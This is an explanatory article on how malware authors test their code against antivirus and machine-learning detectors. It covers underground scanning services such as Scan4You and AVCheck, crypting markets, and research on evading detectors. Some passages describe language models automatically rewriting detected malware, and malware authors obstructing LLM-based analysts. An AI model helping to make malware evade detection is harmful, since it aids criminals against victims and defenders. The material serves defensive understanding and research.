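# When attackers use AI to test malware against AI defenders

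## Why does it matter if an attacker can test against the detector?

*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines malware as a program covertly inserted into another program to destroy data, run intrusive code or otherwise compromise the victim's machine. Most office computers run a security product that looks for malware and blocks it. Malware writers can usually obtain the same products, and some test their work against them before releasing it. Attackers and defenders now also have language models that read and write code, so testing and rewriting malware take less effort.

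A detector is any system that decides whether a file or program is malicious, and its verdict is malicious, suspicious or benign. The oldest detectors search for signatures. Nachenberg's *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997) describes how antivirus researchers took each new virus apart, found a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to it and present in every copy, and added that sequence to the scanner's list. Signature matching is a form of static inspection, which judges a file by its contents without running it. Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does when it runs, such as trying to list every file on a disk or write into other programs, two examples from IEEE's *Anti-virus Software*. An endpoint security product is the modern descendant of antivirus software. It runs on each laptop or server (the "endpoint") and combines these methods. Such products began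 using machine learning and cloud infrastructure in the 2010s, according to *A Short History of Antimalware*.

To evade signature detection, virus writers encrypted the body of the virus, and later changed the decryption code with every infection. Vendors responded by running each suspect program in a simulated computer until the virus decrypted itself. That worked, but Nachenberg pointed out that simulating each file for five minutes would have caught almost everything and made the product too slow to use.

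### The testing loop

The contest that Nachenberg described took place in public. A virus spread, researchers got a copy, vendors shipped a signature, and the author tried again. An attacker who has the product can run the same contest in private through a testing loop, checking malware against the detector, changing it if the detector catches it, and checking again before release.

MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, records that the hacking group OilRig tested malware samples against antivirus products and then modified them to avoid detection. Criminals could also pay for this testing. Counter-antivirus services such as the now defunct Scan4You ran customers' malware through many antivirus products and promised not to share it with antivirus makers. MITRE considers the practice hard to prevent and suggests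 that defenders watch for its traces, such as a similar file with a different signature appearing on a machine soon after a security product flagged a tool there. Defenders can find these traces only if the attacker tests on the victim's computer rather than their own.

Private testing also distorts the detection rates people use to judge detectors. Suppose a product catches 99 of every 100 new malicious samples. A laboratory that collects and scans samples will correctly report a detection rate of 99%. But if an attacker makes 100 variants of one program, scans them privately and releases only the one that the product misses, customers will encounter only that variant, and the product's detection rate against it on the day of release will be zero.

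The 99% detection rate still matters because it affects how many attempts an attacker needs. If every variant had an independent 1% chance of slipping through, the attacker would need 100 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A product that caught 99.9% would raise the average to 1,000 attempts, a serious obstacle if each one takes a programmer an afternoon but a minor one if each costs a few cents. Real variants are not independent, however. The second attempt may succeed if the detector relies on an incidental string in the file, while the thousandth may still fail if it relies on something the malware needs to work.

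Some of the attackers a vendor's customers face test their malware and some don't. Suppose a product catches 99% of untested malware, but attackers have tested one released sample in ten and confirmed that it evades the product. The product would then catch about 89% of the malware its customers encounter. This selection effect applies only to the version of the detector that the attacker tested. An update the next morning may catch the sample, and so may a different product on the same network. Souppaya and Scarfone recommended combining several detection techniques for roughly this reason, to raise the odds that at least one works. An extra layer adds less protection if the attacker could test against it too.

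### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Testing malware against a perfect detector would be pointless, but Fred Cohen showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), and again in *Computer Viruses* (1987), that nobody can write one.

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. If there were a perfect detector, D, it would always finish and return "virus" for every virus and for nothing else. But then someone could write a program that contains D, runs D on itself and does the opposite of the verdict. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D was wrong. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so D was wrong again, and therefore no such D can exist. In effect, Cohen's program does once, while it runs, what an attacker does repeatedly when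 testing malware against a detector.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same result another way. It adds an infection step to the end of any program P that itself infects nothing. The combined program behaves as a virus only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

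Both proofs show that every detector that always returns a verdict is wrong about some program. They don't show how many such programs exist or whether an attacker would ever come across one, and Evans stresses that the mathematics doesn't rule out a detector that is right nearly all the time. Cohen held that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, and for any particular scheme, some virus can evade it. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) later qualified the first claim by showing that some viruses evade every algorithm, even under a looser definition of detection, though Chess and White expected this to have little practical effect.

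Cohen argued that precise detection by behaviour is also impossible. His example was a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. It fits his definition of a virus, but only certain inputs trigger the infection, so predicting it means judging the inputs by their appearance. Evans points out that a defender can also watch a program as it runs and interrupt it, and sees no theoretical reason why this could not work perfectly. The difficulty with this approach is defining malicious behaviour without blocking useful software.

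Vendors can't defeat the testing loop just by making their products stricter, because they also have to keep down the false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that the detector wrongly flags as malicious. A detector that flagged every file would miss no malware, but it would be useless. On a network with a million harmless files, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand means a thousand false alarms.

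Alongside the theorem, Cohen made two practical points that apply more directly to the loop. An attacker who knows a detector's alarm threshold can keep the malware below it, so he suggested thresholds that adapt and are hard to work out from outside. He also thought defenders should use a varied set of defences, because a single virus might beat everyone if they all ran the same one.

### What the attacker knows

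Cohen's program contains a full copy of the detector. Real attackers often have less access to the detector, and how much they have greatly affects how fast they can repeat the loop. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design, and "black-box" for one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to submit queries and see the answers. "Gray-box" covers everything in between, such as knowing which features of a file the detector uses but not how it weighs them.

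For malware, it is useful to distinguish between attackers who have a full copy of the detector, those who see only its verdicts, and those who have no access to it. In *REPLICANT* (2026), a verdict-only attacker submits a file and learns whether the detector labels it "benign" or "malicious", with no confidence score. Without a score, the attacker can't tell whether a change helped a little unless it changes the verdict. The attacker in *More Is Never Less* (2026) has no access and makes random changes without knowing what the detector examines. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that full-copy access was a realistic assumption for one file-checking system in actual use.

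An attacker who buys an antivirus product has an intermediate level of access to the detector. They can get unlimited verdicts on their own machine, but extracting the model inside the product takes more work. If the product sends files to the vendor's servers for a verdict, the vendor at least sees the queries.

Defenders who evaluate their own detectors usually assume the strongest attacker. NIST explains that this reveals the worst case. *REPLICANT* adds that a test with restricted access cannot separate how robust the detector is from how hard it is to find its weak points from outside. That difficulty can disappear quickly if a copy of the detector leaks.

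### Counting queries

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) measures an attacker's difficulty by the number of examples the attacker must submit to the detector. Earlier theory had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their attacker has one example that the detector flags and one that it passes, and can submit others and see the verdicts.

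Formally, a detector is a function c that gives 1 for a malicious item and 0 for a benign one. A cost a(x) measures how much the attacker loses by using the disguised version x instead of the ideal one. For example, a spam message sells less with the product's name removed. The attacker wants the x with the lowest cost for which c(x) = 0. Lowd and Meek call a family of detectors learnable if some method always finds that x with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which keeps the number manageable. If the method only guarantees a cost within k times the minimum, the family is k-learnable.

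They proved results for linear detectors, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. When the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the detector. When the features are yes-or-no and every change counts equally, the attacker can evade the detector with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In that second case, even determining whether a given feature matters is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known, but the attacker can still evade the detector without reconstructing it.

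Lowd and Meek then tried this on spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with thresholds that blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of two filters and three word lists. The attack never found a starting point in 16.3% of the runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. In the rest, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and word list, and the worst case took almost 6.5 million. More than half of the disguises it found were within 17% of the minimum cost.

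Whether 261,000 queries is a lot depends on who can see them. A mail company could notice that many messages were arriving at one test account and close it. On the attacker's own computer, the queries would take a little over seven hours at ten scans a second, and nobody would know. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that an attacker with knowledge of the field could use far fewer queries. Malware could take more, because a program may stop working when it is changed, while an email still works with a different word. They left open how well the attack would work against a filter that its owner frequently retrains.

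### What language models change

Souppaya and Scarfone already observed in 2013 that toolkits let unskilled attackers send a unique sample to each victim, and that products relying largely on signatures could not keep up. The step in the testing loop that took the most effort came after a detector flagged the malware, when somebody who understood the code had to change it without breaking it. Language models can now do much of that work. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a Russian espionage group whose AI-assisted workflow automatically rebuilt and redeployed its tools when security products detected them. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence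 rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure covers only people caught misusing a model, so it doesn't show how common the practice is among malware authors generally.

Signatures also work poorly against code that a model writes for a single break-in. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) covers a script that the security firm Huntress recovered from an incident on 3 June 2026. The script was a one-off, so a signature for it would protect nobody else, and the advice to defenders was to look for the underlying behaviour.

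Defenders also use LLM analysts, which are language models that examine code or file data and give a verdict or an explanation. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware authors' attempts to obstruct this kind of analysis.

Attackers and defenders sometimes use the same model. An LLM analyst may run on a model that a provider sells to the public, or on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. An attacker who guesses the model correctly can test malware against something close to the defender's analyst without touching the defender's product. If the model is open-weight, the attacker lacks only the defender's instructions and whatever other data the analyst receives. Cohen's worry about everyone running the same defence applies fairly strongly here. Defenders can also use the model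 to generate malware variants and find the gaps in their own detectors before attackers do.

So far, little of this has shown up on ordinary computers. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, examined 405 malware samples that involved AI and found that only 12 had appeared on endpoints the security company protects. Most of the others were proofs of concept, security tests or researchers' submissions. But a vendor can count only what its own products detect, and malware that its author has already tested against those products is the most likely to be missed.

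## How did underground scanning services work, and did closing them help?

An attacker can test malware against one antivirus product by buying it, but testing against thirty takes more work. The attacker has to get thirty licences, keep the products from interfering with each other, update them every day, and stop them from sending suspicious files back to their makers. Counter-antivirus services did this work once for all their customers and sold them the scan results.

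### Scanners that share files and scanners that don't

Defenders also run files through many products at once. The best-known service for this is VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and see the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines (the parts of antivirus products that do the scanning). VirusTotal shares the files and verdicts with security companies, so a sample that one company catches soon reaches the others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says this sharing makes it harder for criminals to operate and has led some of them to use crypting services.

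A malware author who tested on VirusTotal would get accurate verdicts but would also give unreleased malware to the companies whose products it has to get past, so each round of testing would make the next one harder. A counter-antivirus service runs the same commercial engines without sharing the files. In *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the U.S. Department of Justice explains that legitimate scanners share data about uploads with antivirus makers and tell their users so. Scan4You, the largest counter-antivirus service of its time, told users they could upload files anonymously and promised to share nothing. VirusTotal's scans are free, so Scan4You's customers were paying for that promise.

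### Scan4You's business

Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Riga, and Jurijs Martisevs ran Scan4You from 2009 until May 2017. The security company Trend Micro, which investigated them for five years, traced their criminal careers back to at least 2006. They had taken part in Eva Pharmacy, a spam operation that sold prescription drugs illegally, and had helped spread banking malware. That history probably helped the business, because customers had to trust the operators with malware that no antivirus company had seen yet, and other criminals already knew them.

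Some counter-antivirus services may have begun as in-house tools. In *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, Trend Micro gives the example of the criminal group Rove Digital and suggests that such a group might first share its tool with business associates and later sell access to anyone. By the time Trend Micro studied Scan4You, anybody could sign up and pay by PayPal, WebMoney or Bitcoin. A single scan cost 15 cents, while a $30 monthly plan included 100,000 scans, or 0.03 cents each.

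Scan4You tested files against more than 30 engines, according to Trend Micro. An attacker would need a thousand attempts on average to get past a detector that catches 99.9% of variants. At the bulk price, those attempts would cost 30 cents, or about $9 if Scan4You counted each engine as a separate scan.

Scan4You had an API that let other programs submit files automatically, so customers didn't have to visit the website. The developer of Citadel, a widely used malware toolkit, used the API to build Scan4You into the toolkit. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Criminals had therefore automated the checking step of the testing loop years before language models could write useful code, though people and crypting services still did the rewriting.

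Other scanning services resold Scan4You's results under their own names, including Indetectables for Spanish speakers and RazorScanner for Germans. reFUD.me, a medium-sized service with a British owner, also used Scan4You's API. Police arrested reFUD.me's owner in 2015 and RazorScanner's in April 2016. A court sentenced reFUD.me's owner to two years in prison in January 2018, after an investigation by the UK's National Crime Agency with Trend Micro's help. Because several services depended on Scan4You, closing it could affect more of the market than its direct customers.

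Scan4You earned less than the crimes it supported. Trend Micro combined the scans it could observe with the price list and estimated that the service made up to $15,000 a month in 2013. That equals 500 customers on the $30 plan, or 100,000 single scans. According to the Justice Department, the service had at least thousands of users at its height, so many of them probably paid only for occasional scans. Trend Micro thought income might later have doubled or tripled, which would still have been small beside the proceeds of click fraud or online bank fraud. Usage fell from autumn 2013 until about April 2016, then recovered.

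### How Trend Micro watched a secret service

Scan4You's operators did try to keep their promise. Antivirus products often report what they find to the vendor, so the operators switched off this reporting for file scans in Trend Micro's product. File scans still worked because an engine can scan a file on its own.

But the operators also let customers check web addresses, domain names and IP addresses. A vendor keeps its records of dangerous addresses in a reputation system on its own computers and updates them constantly, so the only way to check an address against Trend Micro's records was to send Trend Micro a query. From 2012, the company's researchers could see all the reputation checks that Scan4You made against their system.

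These queries were valuable because malware authors usually checked their addresses just before starting a campaign, to make sure that no vendor had yet blocked the page that would infect visitors or the server that would control infected machines. Trend Micro learned of many of these addresses before any victim had come across them, and in many cases blocked them in advance. An attacker who saw a clean result would have thought it was safe to start, even though the check had revealed the address to Trend Micro.

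Two rival services, VirusCheckMate and AVDetect, made the same mistake as Scan4You. Their operators switched off the reporting of file scans but still sent reputation checks to Trend Micro, so its researchers could compare the three services' traffic. Scan4You was always the largest. The comparison was incomplete because Trend Micro had only sampled data, and the queries contained addresses, not malware files. It would have learned nothing from a customer who scanned files and never checked an address.

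Finding out who ran the service took more ordinary detective work. Bondars had registered domains for his banking malware with a Gmail account that showed his real name and a photograph he also used on Facebook. He hosted Scan4You's servers on the corporate network of a Latvian internet provider. Trend Micro worked closely with the FBI from spring 2014. In 2017, the FBI had both men arrested in Latvia and brought to the United States.

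Scan4You closed five years after Trend Micro first looked at it. During that time, thousands of attackers tested their malware there, and Trend Micro blocked some of their addresses. Closing the service stopped the testing, but it also meant the researchers could no longer observe it. Defenders face this trade-off whenever they find a channel that attackers wrongly believe is private.

### The trial and the $20.5 billion loss

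Martisevs pleaded guilty in March 2018. Bondars went to trial in Virginia, where a jury convicted him that May after five days. *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, lists the charges as conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking), conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and computer intrusion with intent to cause damage. He faced up to 35 years in prison. In September, Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced him to 14 years, followed by three years of supervised release.

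At sentencing the court found a loss of $20.5 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice did not explain how the court reached this figure, and the losses the department described in detail total about $0.8 billion, or 4% of it. A Scan4You customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers and 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from one retailer's shops, costing the retailer about $292 million. Citadel accounts for the other $500 million or so.

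US sentencing guidelines may account for most of the gap. They count each stolen card number as a loss of at least $500, whether or not anyone spent money with it. Forty million card numbers at $500 each come to $20 billion, and Citadel's $500 million would bring the total to $20.5 billion. The close match makes this explanation likely, though the Justice Department's announcement doesn't confirm it. If the court did calculate the loss this way, the $20.5 billion is a measure of the offence's seriousness for sentencing, not of the money victims lost.

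Even the smaller figures don't measure how much difference Scan4You made. The retailer's attackers tested their malware there, but they might have succeeded with another scanner or without testing at all. The jury had to decide whether Bondars knowingly helped criminals, not how many break-ins would have failed without the service.

### AVCheck

On 27 May 2025, eight years after Scan4You went offline, authorities in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland took down AVCheck, a service of similar importance. In *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, the Netherlands Police describe it as one of the largest counter-antivirus services that criminals used worldwide. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the suppliers that malware gangs depend on. According to CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025),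 the takedown was the fourth major action against malware operations within a week.

The authorities seized a server and four domains, which The Hacker News (2025) lists as AvCheck.net, Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru. The Dutch police describe Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru as services related to AVCheck, and US prosecutors treated all four domains as the work of one crypting syndicate. The group sold the two steps of the testing loop separately, so a customer could have malware disguised at one site and then test the result at another.

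The U.S. Department of Justice reports in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that investigators made undercover purchases from the sites and analysed the services to confirm that they were designed for crime. Prosecutors allege that email addresses and other data connect the services to known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. These groups had attacked organisations in the Houston area and abroad.

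The Dutch police also built a fake AVCheck login page that warned users who tried to sign in. This seems a sensible tactic, because a counter-antivirus service depends on customers believing that nobody else can see what they upload. The warning may weaken that belief and make former customers hesitate to trust the next service that makes the same promise. The police also said that the investigation had produced important evidence about users as well as administrators, and that they had worked with antivirus makers through Project Melissa, a Dutch partnership between public authorities and companies.

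The main suspect, a 33-year-old Dutch citizen whom the authorities have not named, reportedly removed himself from the Dutch population register and left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the takedown, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*. Dutch military police arrested him at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on a Sunday evening in January 2026, when he flew back. Dutch prosecutors announced the arrest the following week, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network* adds that data from the seized servers also led investigators to two Amsterdam companies that allegedly helped run the platform. Police seized the man's phones and computers and kept him in custody. Press reports of the arrest mention no formal charges, and the allegations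 remain unproven.

### Which laws cover a scanning service?

Running thirty antivirus engines on a server is legal, and security companies do it every day. A private scan can also be legitimate, since companies hired to attack a client's network to find its weaknesses may not want to publish their tools. The law therefore has to distinguish services by their purpose.

US prosecutors treated Bondars as a participant in his customers' crimes. Two of his three convictions were for conspiracy, an agreement with others to commit an offence, and the third included aiding and abetting an intrusion. Prosecutors could point to features of his service such as the offer of anonymity, the promise to withhold files from antivirus makers, and the integration with Citadel. Undercover purchases also help, because a service openly marketed to malware authors is hard to present as a neutral tool.

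The United Kingdom has an offence that applies more directly. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or supply an "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, intending someone to use it for hacking or a similar offence. It is also a crime to supply an article believing that someone is likely to use it that way. Prosecutors don't need to prove an agreement with any particular customer. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with the 35 that Bondars faced.

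The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, calls for its members to adopt similar offences. Article 6 covers the production and sale of devices, including computer programs, designed or adapted primarily for committing offences such as illegal access to computers. It requires criminal intent and exempts tools for the authorised testing or protection of a system. Members can opt out of much of the article. The wording doesn't clearly cover counter-antivirus services, because the engines they use were designed to catch malware. A prosecutor would probably argue that the operators had adapted the engines for crime by blocking their reports to the vendors and selling the scan results to malware authors.

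Where operators are located has mattered as much as the wording of the law. Latvian police and prosecutors helped the FBI with the Scan4You case, and the AVCheck suspect was arrested only after he returned to the Netherlands. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that operators often host crypting services in countries that tolerate them.

### Where did the customers go?

Closing a scanner achieves little if its customers move to a rival, but Scan4You's customers don't seem to have done so. When Scan4You went offline, Trend Micro expected many of them to move to VirusCheckMate, the only other major counter-antivirus service still running. The number of web reputation checks at VirusCheckMate did not grow significantly after May 2017, however, and Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's users had stopped using public counter-antivirus services.

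This is the best evidence that closures help, since Trend Micro could watch both services in the same way before and after the arrests. It has three weaknesses. First, Trend Micro counted address checks, so it would have missed customers who moved to VirusCheckMate and only scanned files there, and customers who had just seen two operators arrested had good reason to be careful about what they submitted. Second, the observation covers only about the first year. By 2025 AVCheck was one of the largest such services in the world, so the demand for scanning either never went away or came back. Third, a criminal who gives up public scanners may still test malware in private, where Trend Micro could not see it.

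There is good evidence of private testing, at least among organised groups. *Top Tier Target*, published in April 2025 by the endpoint security company SentinelOne, reports that leaked messages showed members of the ransomware group Black Basta testing against several companies' endpoint products, including SentinelOne's, before launching attacks. It also reports that another ransomware group, Nitrogen, posed as real companies to buy genuine licences from small resellers that made few checks on their customers. Sellers on criminal forums offered paid testing against endpoint products in semi-private environments, where attackers could adjust their malware with little risk of exposure. A market in stolen or rented access to security products had also developed, and some groups had offered employees at target companies upwards of $20,000 for inside help.

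Such a private test rig gives an attacker a better idea than Scan4You did of whether malware will be detected on a victim's computer. A service that runs files through antivirus engines mainly tests them against static inspection, while a working endpoint product also tests them against behavioural detection.

SentinelOne's report suggests that closing public scanners has limited reach, because groups that can afford commercial licences under false names probably never relied much on a $30 scanning plan. The report is not evidence that closing AVCheck pushed anyone towards private testing, since it came out a month before the closure and did not count how many groups test this way. The people most likely to lose out are small operators who can't build their own test rig, which fits Trend Micro's view that services like Scan4You made it easier for beginners to move up in cybercrime. Hindering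 those operators is useful, but it leaves organised ransomware groups largely unaffected.

Private rigs can also leak, for much the same reason as Scan4You did, because modern endpoint products depend on a connection to their vendors. SentinelOne looks for unusual use of its management console and of the codes that tie each installation to a customer. It then revokes access, which cuts leaked copies off from the wider platform and makes them less useful to attackers. It also asks its sales and reseller teams to report suspicious licence requests, because checking buyers can stop some rigs before anyone builds them.

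### The market for disguising malware

An attacker learns from a scan only that the malware has to change. Many criminals pay a crypting service to change it, and the market for these services has continued through both scanner closures.

*Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studies crypter services on a large Russian-language cybercrime forum. From about a million posts, the researchers selected 491 threads containing 2,949 posts by 1,058 users between January 2020 and August 2025. A language model extracted details such as prices, and people then reviewed them. A manual check of 100 randomly chosen threads found that labels such as "buyer" and "seller" were 98% accurate.

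They found that sellers offered crypting as a service with regular maintenance. The disguise consists of an encrypted copy of the malware and a stub, a small program that decrypts and runs it. Once antivirus companies recognise a stub, they can catch every file that uses it. Sellers therefore replace their stubs often, sometimes every 24 to 48 hours, and the most common kind of buyer runs continuous campaigns on a budget of $500 to $3,000 a month. Advertised prices varied widely according to how much the buyer wanted the seller to do:

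| What the buyer pays for | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| One file, through an automated chat bot | $7 to $250 |
| One file, by hand | $10 to $1,000 |
| A subscription with frequent updates | $20 to $3,000 a month |
| The crypting tool itself, or its source code | $1,500 to $20,000 |
| A developer working only for the buyer | $2,000 to $15,000 a month |

These are asking prices. Jeannot and colleagues could not see how many sales took place or how well the products worked, and they searched only one forum. Experienced members there believed most sellers were frauds or did poor work.

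*Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them*, from the intelligence company Recorded Future, covers 24 sellers who were active in the year to May 2026. Much of what they charged for was quickly disguising malware again after it was detected. One seller's $2,500 monthly plan, in which up to five customers shared a stub, promised a new disguise within 24 to 48 hours, while a $20,000 package promised one almost at once. Another seller claimed to change customers' files every ten minutes. Recorded Future cautioned that such claims need to be confirmed with real samples.

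Recorded Future also estimated the total proceeds of three of these sellers, at about $83,000, $167,000 and $3.6 million. The last had been in business for five years, so it averaged $60,000 a month, four times Trend Micro's highest estimate of what Scan4You was making in 2013. The three totals vary too much to be a good guide to the typical seller, but they are consistent with the idea that disguising malware brings in more money than checking it. Scans are cheap to provide and almost identical each time, whereas disguising malware has required new skilled work whenever defenders catch up.

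Because each disguise is short-lived, the signatures that defenders share also go out of date quickly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that by the time one defender has found a crypted file and told others how to detect it, criminals may already have disguised the malware again. Defenders therefore have to share more detections.

Sources disagree about who benefits from crypting services. Recorded Future thinks high prices and checks on buyers' reputations often limit them to established criminals and larger groups. The Australian Cyber Security Centre believes they help beginners, and found automated crypting from $25 a file. The price list supports the Australian view for the cheapest services. But beginners are the buyers most likely to be cheated, since they have no trusted supplier, so the low prices may make the market look more accessible than it is.

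### What crypting sellers need scanners for

Criminals also use counter-antivirus services to guard against fraud in the sale of crypting, which disguises malware. A buyer can't easily tell whether a disguise works, and testing it on VirusTotal would ruin it, so sellers show results from a scanner that doesn't share files. Recorded Future describes a 2023 advertisement in which the seller claimed that 18 of AVCheck's 25 engines had detected a sample before crypting and that none did afterwards. Some sellers guarantee three to seven days without detection and will disguise the file again for free if an engine catches it sooner. This guarantee works only if the buyer and seller accept the same scanner's results.

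Closing a trusted scanner could therefore hurt the crypting market even if every serious malware author had a private testing setup, because buyers would lose their way of checking what they had bought. The effect would last until buyers and sellers settled on another scanner, and they already had alternatives. Jeannot and colleagues found that sellers on the forum used results from other scanners as well as AVCheck, and Recorded Future reports that sellers now most often rely on a scanner that was still operating in 2026. In April 2026, less than a year after the AVCheck seizure, a seller used a link to that scanner as proof that a disguise worked.

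Jeannot and colleagues also cite an eleven-year study of another forum by Ugur Akyazi, who found that supply and demand stayed stable after police took down major marketplaces. Akyazi measured many kinds of criminal services, and losing a marketplace is different from losing a scanner, but the result still makes it less likely that one seizure would shrink the crypting trade for long.

After the AVCheck seizure, neither the police nor Recorded Future published anything like Trend Micro's before-and-after count of address checks. One advertisement shows that a substitute was available, but not how many of AVCheck's customers moved to it, built their own testing setups or gave up. The investigators have evidence about AVCheck's users, so they may be able to find out.

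## What did research on evading machine-learning detectors establish?

Criminals who paid for private scans left few records of how often a changed file got past a detector. Since about 2017, university and company researchers have published similar tests, mostly against detectors built with machine learning. They report an evasion rate, the share of malicious samples that a detector caught at first but missed after the samples were changed. Published rates run from about 10% to 100%. Interpreting a rate requires knowing which detector the researchers attacked, whether the changed malware still worked, and whether the detector was in use on real computers.

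### How a detector learns from files

To build a machine-learning malware detector, developers start with a large collection of files labelled malicious or harmless. The labels often come from older products. For example, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) counted an Android app as malicious if at least four of VirusTotal's engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. Software then converts each file into a list of numbers called features, such as how many readable strings it contains and how often each byte value occurs. A training algorithm adjusts the model until malicious files get high scores and harmless files get low ones. The developers then choose a threshold, and the detector classifies any file that scores above it as malicious.

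Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a machine-learning detector on 100,000 Windows files. At the threshold they chose, it caught about 90% of malicious files and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones.

Pierazzi and colleagues write a file as z, its list of features as φ(z) and its score as h(φ(z)). Under static inspection, the score is calculated without observing what the program does when it runs, so two programs that do exactly the same thing can have different features and therefore different scores. Training also favors any feature that separates malicious files from harmless ones, whether or not it has to do with harm. If most harmless files in the training collection carried a publisher's name and most malicious ones didn't, the model would learn to score named files lower,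 though a program runs the same way with or without a name.

Anderson and colleagues list other sources of error. Malware changes after training ends, and the model fits even its training files only approximately. Some malicious and harmless files have features so similar that no model could separate them perfectly. Developers also set the detection threshold high to limit false alarms, so a file that looks fairly suspicious can still pass.

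### The first attacks on neural detectors

In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), Raff, Barker and colleagues tried to detect malware without hand-picked features. Their neural network, MalConv, took in a program's raw bytes, a sequence of over two million steps, and learned which patterns mattered. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) credits MalConv with starting a line of research that has since moved to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

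MalConv, a research model rather than a product, soon became a standard target. A neural network's score changes smoothly with its internal inputs, so anyone with a full copy can calculate the gradient, which shows which changes would move the score most. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) showed that an attacker could use the gradient to evade MalConv, and *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) studied attacks on the same network. Pierazzi and colleagues later noted that the attack in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* left the malicious code intact, but that a simple clean-up of the file before scanning could have undone the changes.

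Anderson and colleagues also reviewed attacks on other research detectors:

| Detector attacked | What the attacker had | Evasion rate | Did the changed malware still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for Android apps | Full copy | 50% to 84% | Unknown, because the researchers changed only lists of features and made no files |
| Two detectors for PDF documents | Scores | 100% | Yes, according to checks in a sandbox |
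| Detectors for PDF documents | Verdicts only | 100% | Yes, according to checks on behaviour |
| Detector that inspected Windows files | Its answers and its full list of features | 100% | The researchers did not ensure it |

The PDF results are the strongest in the table because the researchers ran the changed files in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which analysts can safely run malware and record what it does. The first and last rows measure an easier task, because a list of numbers doesn't have to keep working after it is changed, as a file does.

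### Learning from verdicts alone

Anderson and colleagues gave their own attacker less information. It could submit Windows files to the detector but received only the verdicts. The attacker was a program that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards success. It could change each file up to ten times.

On files that neither the program nor the detector was trained on, the program evaded the detector 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the type of malware. Random changes did almost as well, at 9% to 23%. Each comparison used at most 200 files, so a gap of one to three percentage points is at most six files, too few to show that the learning helped.

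Random changes reduced detection by commercial engines more than learned changes did. For the most varied set of malware, the median number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file was 54 out of 65 before changes, 26 after the learned changes and 16 after the random ones. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that VirusTotal doesn't run vendors' full products, so customers may have had better protection than these numbers suggest. Even so, an attacker could lower the count without knowing how the detectors worked.

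The researchers had allowed only changes that should have left a program working. When they ran ten of the evasive files, two failed. Ten files are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the researchers found the result troubling because they had assumed that no file would fail. They also retrained the detector on evasive ransomware, which cut the evasion rate for ransomware from 12% to 8%.

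### The realism problem

Many studies did not run even ten files. Pierazzi and colleagues counted over 1,600 papers on attacking machine learning in the previous six years. Roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those changed only features rather than real files. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) also describes early malware attacks as limited to features, and says attacking real files is much harder.

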